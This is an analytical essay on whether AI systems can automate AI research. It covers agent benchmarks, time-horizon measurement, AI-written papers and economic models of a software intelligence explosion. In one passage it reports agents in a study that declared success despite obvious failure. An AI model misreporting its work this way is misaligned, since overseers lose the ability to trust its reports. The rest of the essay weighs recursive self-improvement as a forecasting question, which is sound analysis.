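One run by Claude Opus 4.5 shows both the skill and the lack of foresight. The agent wrote a training program for a programming benchmark, including a filter to keep test questions out of the data. It then started a training run that would have taken nearly 15 hours, when it had less than ten hours left. The training run timed out after almost six hours. The agent cut the data to a tenth, fixed an unrelated software error and finished with a score of 37.3%, up from zero, at a cost of $4.62 in model fees.

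Later work gives the agents more help. *TrainExplorer* (2026) compares newer general-purpose agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with systems that researchers built for post-training. One of these systems, AutoTrainess, gives the agent structured tools that incorporate human training expertise, so a higher score with them is partly a human contribution. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) instead tries to build the skill into the model by generating many post-training tasks and training agents on their own attempts. This is closer to a recursive loop because a model learns to train models.

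### How long a task can agents complete?

METR combines results from many tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, here the usual 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes and that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. By June 2026, Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months. Its examples were Claude Opus 3 (March 2024) at about four minutes, Claude Sonnet 3.7 (a year later) at about an hour and a half, and Claude Opus 4.6 (a year after that) at 12 hours.

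The newest value is only a lower bound. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. On its tracker, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The way METR calculates a horizon explains why:

1. METR pays experts to attempt the tasks and records how long they take.
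2. It runs the AI agent six times on each task.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. It reads off the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

To find that point, METR needs enough tasks on both sides of it, including long ones that the agent usually fails. If an agent solves most of the longest tasks, the curve passes 50% where there are few tasks or none. The estimate then depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and one faulty task could move it by hours. So the recent trend is based on models with horizons of up to about 12 hours, and nobody can tell from these data whether it continued. METR can extend the range by adding longer tasks, but an expert who attempts a week-long task has to spend a week on it. When METR enlarged the collection in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new values generally lay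 within the old margins of error (METR, 2026).

Even a well-measured time horizon isn't enough to determine which tasks a laboratory can safely hand over. GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, recommends the whole curve of success rates as a more complete summary than the 50% point.

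The tasks are also easier to hand over than real research because each comes with full instructions and a score that a computer can calculate. METR likens its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and a researcher who does know it would often be faster. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. A 12-hour horizon therefore applies to well-specified, automatically scored software tasks, and few of a researcher's daily tasks are like that.

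### Deciding what to do next

Research judgement is harder to test, because many choices have no correct answer to check against. Anthropic tried to get around this by using hindsight. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. In each of 129 sessions, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It then gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better.

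Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which its researchers had chosen badly, so the result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. Anthropic says this itself and reports a check on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong and the models won only about 20% of the time. If these two sets represent the two kinds of decision, Claude would make the better choice more often than the researchers only if they chose badly in more than two-thirds of all research decisions. Claude's advice could still be useful, but researchers who are about to choose badly don't know it, so they don't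 know when to follow it.

### Whole projects

Anthropic also had agents run an entire research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A strong model trained on correct answers outperforms its weak supervisor, and the score was the share of that gap the strong model closed with only the supervisor's help. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude-based agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another, closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

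The agents designed every experiment, which is more than optimising a piece of code. But they could check each idea against a numerical measure, and much research has no such measure until someone decides what would count as an answer.

Peer review is one way to judge research without a fixed score. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference, where reviewers didn't know who had written them. The system had generated the ideas, run the experiments and written the text. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Intology, another company, reported that its system Zochi got a paper into the main proceedings of the ACL conference, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

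Acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also generate papers cheaply, submit many and report only the successes. Sakana disclosed that two of its three submissions failed, which makes its result easier to interpret. Workshops also have lower standards for acceptance than main conferences.

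Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, reported all their attempts. They built a pipeline of six agents, each responsible for a stage of the research, and tried to produce four machine-learning papers. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth got into Agents4Science 2025, an experimental venue that required an AI system as first author. The two researchers list six recurring failures:

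- The agents fell back on whatever was common in their training data.
- They drifted from the planned method when the implementation became difficult.
- They lost track of earlier work during long tasks.
- They declared success despite obvious failure.
- They knew too little about the field.
- They showed weak scientific taste in designing experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues designed a more demanding test. They gave an agent the central questions of two good papers that were not yet public, then asked each paper's authors to review the agent's work. The agent couldn't look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. One question was how far researchers can control the "personas" that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble its training data. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000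 of model credits for each question and access to GPUs.

The AI system did all the engineering. It surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable text. Before the test, nine of eleven surveyed colleagues had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

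The papers were poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, one received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues traced the failure to the agents' early decisions. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and gave up the ideas within the first ten hours. They then wrote papers about those results. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent, although they could see their budget throughout.

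The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and the review model that they ran themselves never recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, without revisiting the design. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The reviews therefore don't show that AI systems can already recognise good research and only need to learn to produce it.

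Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Such bias could turn a borderline paper into a rejection, but it hardly explains scores of 1 and 2 for papers that also broke the conference's page limit. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold produced similar results.

A comparison with Trehan and Chopra's study suggests that AI systems have improved faster at execution than at judgement. Three of the four projects in that study broke down in implementation or evaluation, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed every experiment it chose to run. The earlier agents also declared success too readily, but Claude gave up attractive claims when the data didn't support them. In both studies, the AI systems designed some experiments poorly. The comparison is only a rough indication because the systems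 and tasks differed, but it agrees with the benchmarks.

### What the companies' own measures count

Anthropic introduced an "R&D Automation Index" in September 2026 to track how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from level 0, where people work without AI, to level 5, where AI works without people. At level 3, the AI "collaborates" and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026, 26% of the work was at level 4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, so about two-thirds of the work still involved close human direction. Claude hadn't reached level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

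The word "leads" overstates what a level 4 system does. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports the same figure, and "drives" in the headline overstates the system's role even more. A level 4 system starts from a prompt written by a person who has already decided that the task is worth doing, whereas a level 5 system would have to find the problem itself.

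According to Mint, Anthropic built the index itself from its own internal work records, such as Slack messages. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large for the method alone to explain. But outsiders can't check how Anthropic separated collaborating from leading, and much of the increase could come from borderline tasks.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people still choose and specify the tasks. OpenAI's staff also decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

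OpenAI's data show how much direction the intern needs. An AI classifier judged whether each task in researchers' sessions with coding agents had succeeded, excluding those with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July 2026, but over the last six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An intervention might be a brief correction or a change of direction, and the agent deserves much more credit for the result in the first case. The announcement is compatible with the rejected papers, since a system can be good at well-defined tasks of a few days and still fail at an open question that takes months.

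### Is research taste the next skill to be learned?

The remaining human contribution is mostly what researchers call taste, a sense of which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Anthropic leans towards the view that AI systems will learn taste as they learned other things that once seemed out of reach, such as explaining why a joke is funny. It also considers the possibility that a great researcher's judgement cannot come from more compute and data and would require a new architecture.

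One reason to expect taste to come late is that it may have no automatic score. Developers have improved coding agents by letting them attempt tasks that do have one, and this method won't work for taste if taste can't be scored. Kirgis and colleagues argue that agents cannot learn to choose hypotheses, or to decide what evidence would settle a question, by trying to raise a score.

Several research groups have tried to score part of research taste by treating it as a forecasting problem. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a model reads about two research ideas and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks. Without special training, models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing. But *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that after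 training on past results, small models matched or beat frontier models at such comparisons. Chan and colleagues go further and say that AI systems can in some situations predict more accurately than human experts which ideas will work.

Experience seems to matter more here than general ability. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used over 2,600 records of real experiments to test whether models could predict the effect of a proposed change. Giving a model knowledge from earlier experiments could improve its ranking of new proposals more than switching to a different model or letting it reason for longer. When an automated research system used these predictions to decide what to try, its best result improved by 15.8% with knowledge from the same kind of experiment and by 11.6% with knowledge from other kinds. This favours the view that taste can be learned, and AI companies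 hold large private records of what worked and what didn't.

Such lessons take a lot of computing time, though. The recorded experiments used more than 171,000 GPU hours, or about 65 each, whereas a coding agent can often find out within minutes whether its program works. Experiments at frontier scale need far more. In all these tests, the model also ranks ideas that someone has already written down, so the tests don't measure how well it chooses research questions.

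Others doubt that taste matters so much. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI systems could do most of the work that advances the frontier without good taste, while people supply the direction. Kirgis and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on raising well-defined scores. The rejected papers point to a serious obstacle to full automation if it depends mostly on open-ended research, but a minor one if it depends mostly on raising scores.

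"Taste" may also cover several skills that AI systems will acquire at different times. In both of the rejected projects, the agents began with hypotheses close to the human authors' first ideas, but their mistake was to drop them after tests too small to be conclusive. Training could plausibly correct this mistake sooner than a lack of originality, because a laboratory can run the larger test and find out whether the agent gave up too early.

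## Does each advance make the next one harder to find?

Each advance almost certainly makes the next one harder to find, but that alone wouldn't stop a self-improvement loop. If AI systems did all AI research, better systems would also make the research workforce larger or more skilled. Progress would speed up if this workforce grew fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty, and slow down if it didn't. Economists compare the two effects with a standard model that reduces the question to one number, r, the return to research effort.

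### Steady progress from ever more researchers

The best-known evidence comes from *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. The paper compares the rate of progress in several fields with the amount of research behind it, and finds that steady progress required more and more research. For example, the computer chip industry kept up Moore's law, a doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, for decades. But Thorstad reports from the study that the same percentage improvement took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

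Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish caught are in the shallows and bite easily, while those left are deeper and shrewder. Drug research is an even better example than chips. The number of drugs US regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than forty in the 1950s to fewer than one by the 2000s.

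Chip progress stayed steady because the industry kept adding people and money. The number of human researchers can't keep growing like this forever, but the number of AI researchers might, since anyone with enough chips can run more copies of a program. So falling research productivity would slow progress only if the research workforce didn't grow fast enough to make up for it.

Two writers on AI had asked how these effects compare before Bloom and his co-authors published their data. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), called the unknown quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment. If a system spends its thinking on improving its own thinking, how much more thinking does it get back? The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), wrote the question as a fraction:

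rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement.

The result depends heavily on assumptions about recalcitrance. In one of Bostrom's examples, recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. According to Thorstad, the first doubling of intelligence then takes 7.5 months. By 17.9 months the system is a thousand times as intelligent as it was at the start, and its intelligence approaches infinity at month 18. This example assumes that a given amount of effort yields the same percentage gain however advanced the system is. Chip research was very different, so the example shows what would happen if ideas did not get harder to find.

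### The condition for acceleration

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers make AI software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 6 and 18 papers. The workforce only doubles each time, so these doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

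Jones had proposed a general model of this kind in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort. Leaving out a constant, the model is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(1/A) dA/dt = A^(−β) × E^λ.

The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder. If β is 1, doubling software quality halves the growth rate the same team can achieve. If β is 0, percentage gains never get harder, as in Bostrom's example. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, progress is only about 41% faster, perhaps because the researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

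The condition for acceleration then follows in four steps:

1. Suppose that people do the research and their number grows by a constant percentage each year. Software quality eventually also grows at a constant rate, at which the increasing effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty. This happens when β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of E. So A grows λ/β times as fast as E, and this ratio is r.
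2. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Better software provides more AI researchers or better ones, so E is proportional to A.
3. Substituting this into the model makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β).
4. If λ is larger than β, which means that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving but at a falling rate.

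Step 2 is the weakest. Chan and colleagues defend it for two kinds of improvement. The first is straightforward, because if a model needs half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The second is a reduction in the compute needed to train a model, which lets developers use the saving to build a more capable system. Here Chan and colleagues have to assume that greater capability is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

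The threshold is also higher when people still do part of the work. For example, if a 1% improvement in software raises total research effort by only 0.3%, progress accelerates only when r is above 3.3. Cunningham and colleagues write the same condition in terms of elasticities and estimate that today's feedback is still too weak to meet it.

The chip industry shows why the distinction between r and the feedback matters. From 1971 to 2014, hardware capacity doubled about 21 times, while the 18-fold increase in research amounts to only about four doublings. Dividing one by the other gives an r of about 5, even though chips are a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. There was no explosion because better chips help engineers to design chips but don't replace the engineers. (As Chan and colleagues point out, Bloom and his co-authors counted spending on equipment as well as on people,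 so r would be lower for labour alone.)

### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues use the model to estimate how fast a fully automated loop could accelerate. They average estimates for three fields of AI that Ho and Whitfill published in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The calculation runs as follows:

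1. The difference λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes about 76% as long.
2. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency.
3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine.
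4. Nine doublings, each 76% as long as the last, take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. But suppose instead that λ = 0.8 and β = 1.0, so that r is 0.8. Each doubling then takes about 15% longer than the last, and the same nine doublings take more than six years:

| Doubling | Length if r = 1.39 | Total time so far | Length if r = 0.8 | Total time so far |
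|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2nd | 3.4 months | 7.9 months | 5.2 months | 9.7 months |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.5 months | 5.9 months | 15.6 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14.0 months | 7.8 months | 30.3 months |
| 7th | 0.9 months | 16.0 months | 10.3 months | 49.6 months |
| 9th | 0.5 months | 17.2 months | 13.6 months | 75.1 months |

The two paths look similar at first. After eight months, software is about four times as good as at the start in the accelerating case and about three times as good in the other. Measurements of AI progress are hardly precise enough to tell these apart, so it might take a year or more to find out which path AI was on.

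The 17-month figure relies heavily on a high λ. If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This is surprising, because researchers normally duplicate some of each other's work, as Chan and colleagues note. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort, which means a λ well below 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and progress would not accelerate.

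A lower λ would probably go with a lower β, though, because historical data constrain their ratio much better than either value. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues' 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02. If λ and β were both half as large as in the calculation, r would still be 1.39, but reaching a tenfold pace would take about 32 months instead of 17, so the timing is even less certain than r.

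The first doubling could also take much less than 4.5 months, since that figure describes progress with mostly human researchers. Forethought expects full automation to quickly add a very large AI workforce, and suggests a doubling time of perhaps one or two months. If the first doubling took one month and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still become about 30 times as good in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, to the yearly gain that frontier AI now gets from better software, better hardware and higher spending combined. If r were below 1, then, progress could not keep speeding up by itself, but it would not necessarily stop soon.

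### How researchers have estimated r

Nobody has observed a fully automated loop, so the estimates of r come from research done by people. The simplest method, which follows from the first step of the derivation, is to divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the research effort. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues took an existing estimate that software efficiency doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and measured effort by the number of people who published on the subject. This gives an r of 1.45, which implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months.

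They also used a more careful method that accounts for random variation in progress. It starts with a very wide range of possible values for r, from about 0.03 to 37.5, and narrows the range to the values that fit the data. This table shows the results, together with estimates for the whole US economy and for the chess program Stockfish, where the researchers had better data:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty | Measure of research effort |
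|---|---|---|---|
| US economy (Bloom and co-authors) | 0.32 | Not stated | Research spending divided by wages |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 | Test games run by the project |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | Published authors |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | Published authors |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | Published authors |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | Published authors |

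(Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of simple constraints, and SAT solvers determine whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. The ranges are 90% intervals.)

The four estimates that use published authors each rely on a single average rate of progress. With so little data, the researchers could not check whether the model describes these fields. The intervals assume that it does, so they understate the uncertainty.

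Stockfish has much better data, with 255 measurements of its strength and daily records of how many tests its developers ran. It is the only software in the table with a central estimate below 1, although the error is too large to exclude a value above 1. The simple division would have given 2.4, nearly three times the careful estimate. That method works only when effort and output are both growing steadily, and in Stockfish they weren't.

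The figure for the US economy is the lowest, and if AI research resembled the economy as a whole, the loop would quickly die out. But Erdil and colleagues doubt that the data support any precise value. Productivity and the number of researchers both rose so steadily from 1948 to 2014 that the 66 years of data contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. That hypothesis is hard to believe, so the failure to reject it shows how little the data can prove without other evidence.

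Ho and Whitfill added language models and measured effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, and its 90% interval (1.07 to 3.21) lies entirely above 1. The other two intervals (0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71) include 1.

These studies are not independent of each other. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on the earlier estimate for computer vision and on a preliminary analysis of language models by Epoch AI. Ho worked on both studies that produced new estimates, and both measure effort by counting publications. A flaw in that method would affect nearly all the evidence that r is above 1.

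Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a different measure, based on OpenAI's staff and spending from 2022 to 2025. Staff numbers grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language-model software roughly tripled each year. About two-thirds of the research budget went on compute, by their estimate, so they gave compute two-thirds of the weight. With growth rates expressed as natural logarithms, this gives

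r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

If only staff counted as research effort, the same data would give about 1.3. So whether the estimate is above or below the threshold depends on whether compute counts as effort. The calculation also uses the simple division that failed for Stockfish, and it leaves out the many ideas that OpenAI's researchers take from elsewhere.

### Reasons the estimates may be too high

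The most serious problem with these estimates is that compute grew very quickly in the years they cover. Some methods work well only in large models, so researchers could discover their benefits only once they had larger computers. Chan and colleagues mention the Transformer, which brings large gains when trained with a lot of compute but fairly small ones with little. If compute stopped growing, researchers would lose this source of new discoveries, and r would be lower than the historical data suggest.

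Image recognition gives some idea of how much this might matter. Davidson compares Epoch AI's doubling time of nine months with an OpenAI estimate of 16 months, which is based on the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance. Using a fixed level partly excludes methods that help only at larger scales. Using 16 months in the simple division would reduce r for computer vision from 1.45 to about 0.8. The correction is rough because OpenAI's estimate ends in 2019 and Epoch AI's in 2022, but it is large enough to change the result from acceleration to slowdown.

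Ho and Whitfill suggest an even larger correction. If AI researchers multiplied while compute stayed fixed, only the labour part of the research effort would grow. Under a common assumption about how labour and compute combine, giving compute two-thirds of the weight cuts r to a third of its estimated value. Even an estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 0.6. The size of the cut depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

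Author counts may also understate how fast research effort has grown because, as Erdil and colleagues warn, they leave out better equipment and the greater compute available for experiments. If a researcher in 2022 could do much more than one in 2012, effective effort rose faster than the number of researchers, and the true r is lower.

Counting publications can also cause an error in the opposite direction. For example, language models use "residual connections", a design that owes much to work in computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the effort behind language models. If effort grew more slowly in neighbouring fields than in the field itself, including it would lower the measured growth rate of effort and raise the estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill think this slower growth is likely for academic research, whose staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly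 than those of AI companies.

### Reasons the estimates may be too low

Most estimates of r measure how efficiently developers train a base model. They leave out post-training, better prompts and better scaffolds, which can also make a model much more useful. According to Forethought, a single improvement of this kind often raises performance in a particular domain as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase.

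These gains raise r only to the extent that they increase the growth rate of software quality. One large improvement doesn't have much effect over ten years, but a steady series does. If post-training had made growth 50% faster than the measured trend, an r of 1.2 would become 1.8, provided the publication counts already included the people who did this work.

The model may also understate the effect of intelligence. It treats a more capable AI system as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, but even a very large group of mediocre researchers might never have the idea that one brilliant researcher has. If so, research effort would rise faster than software quality, and an r somewhat below 1 could be enough for acceleration. But Ho and Whitfill point out that if intelligence is what matters, it should be the measure of output as well as of effort, and it has plausibly grown much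 more slowly than software efficiency. That would lower r again.

Researchers also disagree about which kind of efficiency belongs in the model. The size of an AI workforce depends most directly on the cost of running a finished model, but the existing estimates for AI mostly concern the cost of training one. The reinforcement-learning estimate in Erdil and colleagues' study concerns how much data training requires. Nobody knows whether r is similar for all three. If running costs are easier to reduce than training costs, the estimates are too low for this purpose.

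The compute correction has the best numerical support of these, and it would bring most of the central estimates below 1. However, the post-training correction could be just as large, and no one has measured it in the same way. The evidence is therefore too weak to say with any confidence whether r is above or below 1.

### Science already improves itself

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, made a broader objection in his essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments, computers and methods, which scientists use to make more discoveries. The number of scientists has also grown enormously. Yet science has advanced at a roughly steady pace, and Chollet expected AI to do the same.

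In the model, however, steady progress is compatible with any value of r. If research effort grows by 5% a year, output grows at a constant rate of about 2.5% a year when r is 0.5 and about 10% when r is 2. The value of r determines whether growth speeds up only when the output itself becomes the research workforce. That has never happened in science. A discovery in physics, for example, may lead to a better instrument, but it doesn't add to the number of physicists.

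Chan and colleagues reply that AI systems would take over more of the research than earlier technologies did, so each software advance would speed up a growing share of it. They accept that earlier technologies also had feedback loops, such as better chips that ran better tools for designing chips. On this view, we can learn little about a strong feedback loop from the history of science, where the loop was weak.

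The reply doesn't answer the whole objection. If instruments and computers have made scientists more productive, then research effort has grown even faster than the number of scientists. Science has needed all of that growth just to keep a steady pace, so r for science must be lower than an estimate based on the number of scientists, which supports Chollet's view that ideas have become much harder to find. Author counts in AI have the same problem.

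Whether progress looks steady also depends on how it is measured. Under Moore's law, hardware capacity grows exponentially while the number of doublings grows linearly. Erdil and colleagues recommend the measure for which exponential growth in effort eventually gives exponential growth in output. The self-improvement loop also depends on how much research the output can do. Chollet's observation would therefore be strong evidence against an explosion if each doubling of software efficiency added the same number of AI researchers, but much weaker evidence if each doubling doubled their number, as it does when the efficiency gain lowers running costs.

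### Thorstad's burden of proof

Defenders of the singularity hypothesis claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by several orders of magnitude. Thorstad considers this so implausible at the outset that only very strong evidence could make it credible. He thinks the evidence instead favours a slowdown, because research in most fields gets harder. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an online digest of his paper, even a small fall in research productivity becomes substantial when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement.

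But the growth of the workforce compounds too. In Chan and colleagues' example, a given percentage improvement becomes about 545 times as hard over the nine doublings. The AI workforce becomes 512 times as large, which, with λ at 1.40, would make its progress about 6,200 times as fast if the difficulty stayed the same. With both effects included, progress is 11 times as fast. If λ were 1, the larger workforce would not quite offset the added difficulty, and Thorstad would be right. So the compounding argument doesn't settle the matter without an estimate of both effects.

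An r above 1 is also not extraordinary in itself. The estimates for chips and SAT solvers are well above 1, and most people wouldn't find what happened in either field implausible. The unprecedented part of the claim is that machines will do all the research, so that their output feeds fully back into the research effort. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, which makes it less clear why acceleration should need such exceptional evidence. However, intervals as wide as 0.38 to 2.71 are not strong evidence for acceleration.

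Thorstad has a better case against long extrapolations. A well-known 1960 model of world population fitted past growth fairly well and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and he cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. An estimate of r from past AI research could fail in the same way. Ho and Whitfill point out that economists developed the model behind r for inputs and outputs that grow by a few percent a year, not by orders of magnitude in a few years. That model also implies that an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes.

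Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits. Whether those limits would prevent a shorter burst depends mainly on how far away they are. In its simulations, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software efficiency could still improve by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude once AI systems can do all of AI research. The nine doublings that lead to a tenfold pace amount to less than three orders of magnitude. If that assumption is even roughly right, physical limits would eventually stop the acceleration, but not within the first 17 months.

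## Could computing power, data or time hold progress back?

In the calculation that gives a tenfold pace in 17 months, the AI workforce grows about 500-fold while the laboratory keeps the same chips. The calculation assumes that all the extra researchers would still have useful work to do. But AI research also needs compute to test ideas, data to train models on, and time for experiments to finish. Whether a shortage of one of these stops the loop depends on how well extra thinking can make up for it.

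### When a scarce input sets a ceiling

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. A farm that is short of labourers can buy a tractor, but a bakery with one oven gains little from hiring a hundred more bakers, because bakers can't replace ovens. If one input becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, σ is the percentage by which a cost-conscious firm shifts its mix of inputs towards the cheaper one. If one input stays fixed, adding more of the other can keep raising output when σ is above 1, but only up to a limit when σ is below 1.

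Whitfill and Wu apply this idea to AI research. Let K be the compute for experiments, L the research labour of people and AI systems, and γ the weight of compute. Total research effort is then

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table shows how much research effort grows when compute stays fixed and γ is 0.5:

| Growth in research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
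|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

If σ is below 1, research can't accelerate endlessly, but it could still speed up a great deal before the shortage of compute stopped it. With a σ of 0.5, even an infinite number of AI researchers would only double the research effort. With a σ of 0.8, the ceiling is 16 times the starting level.

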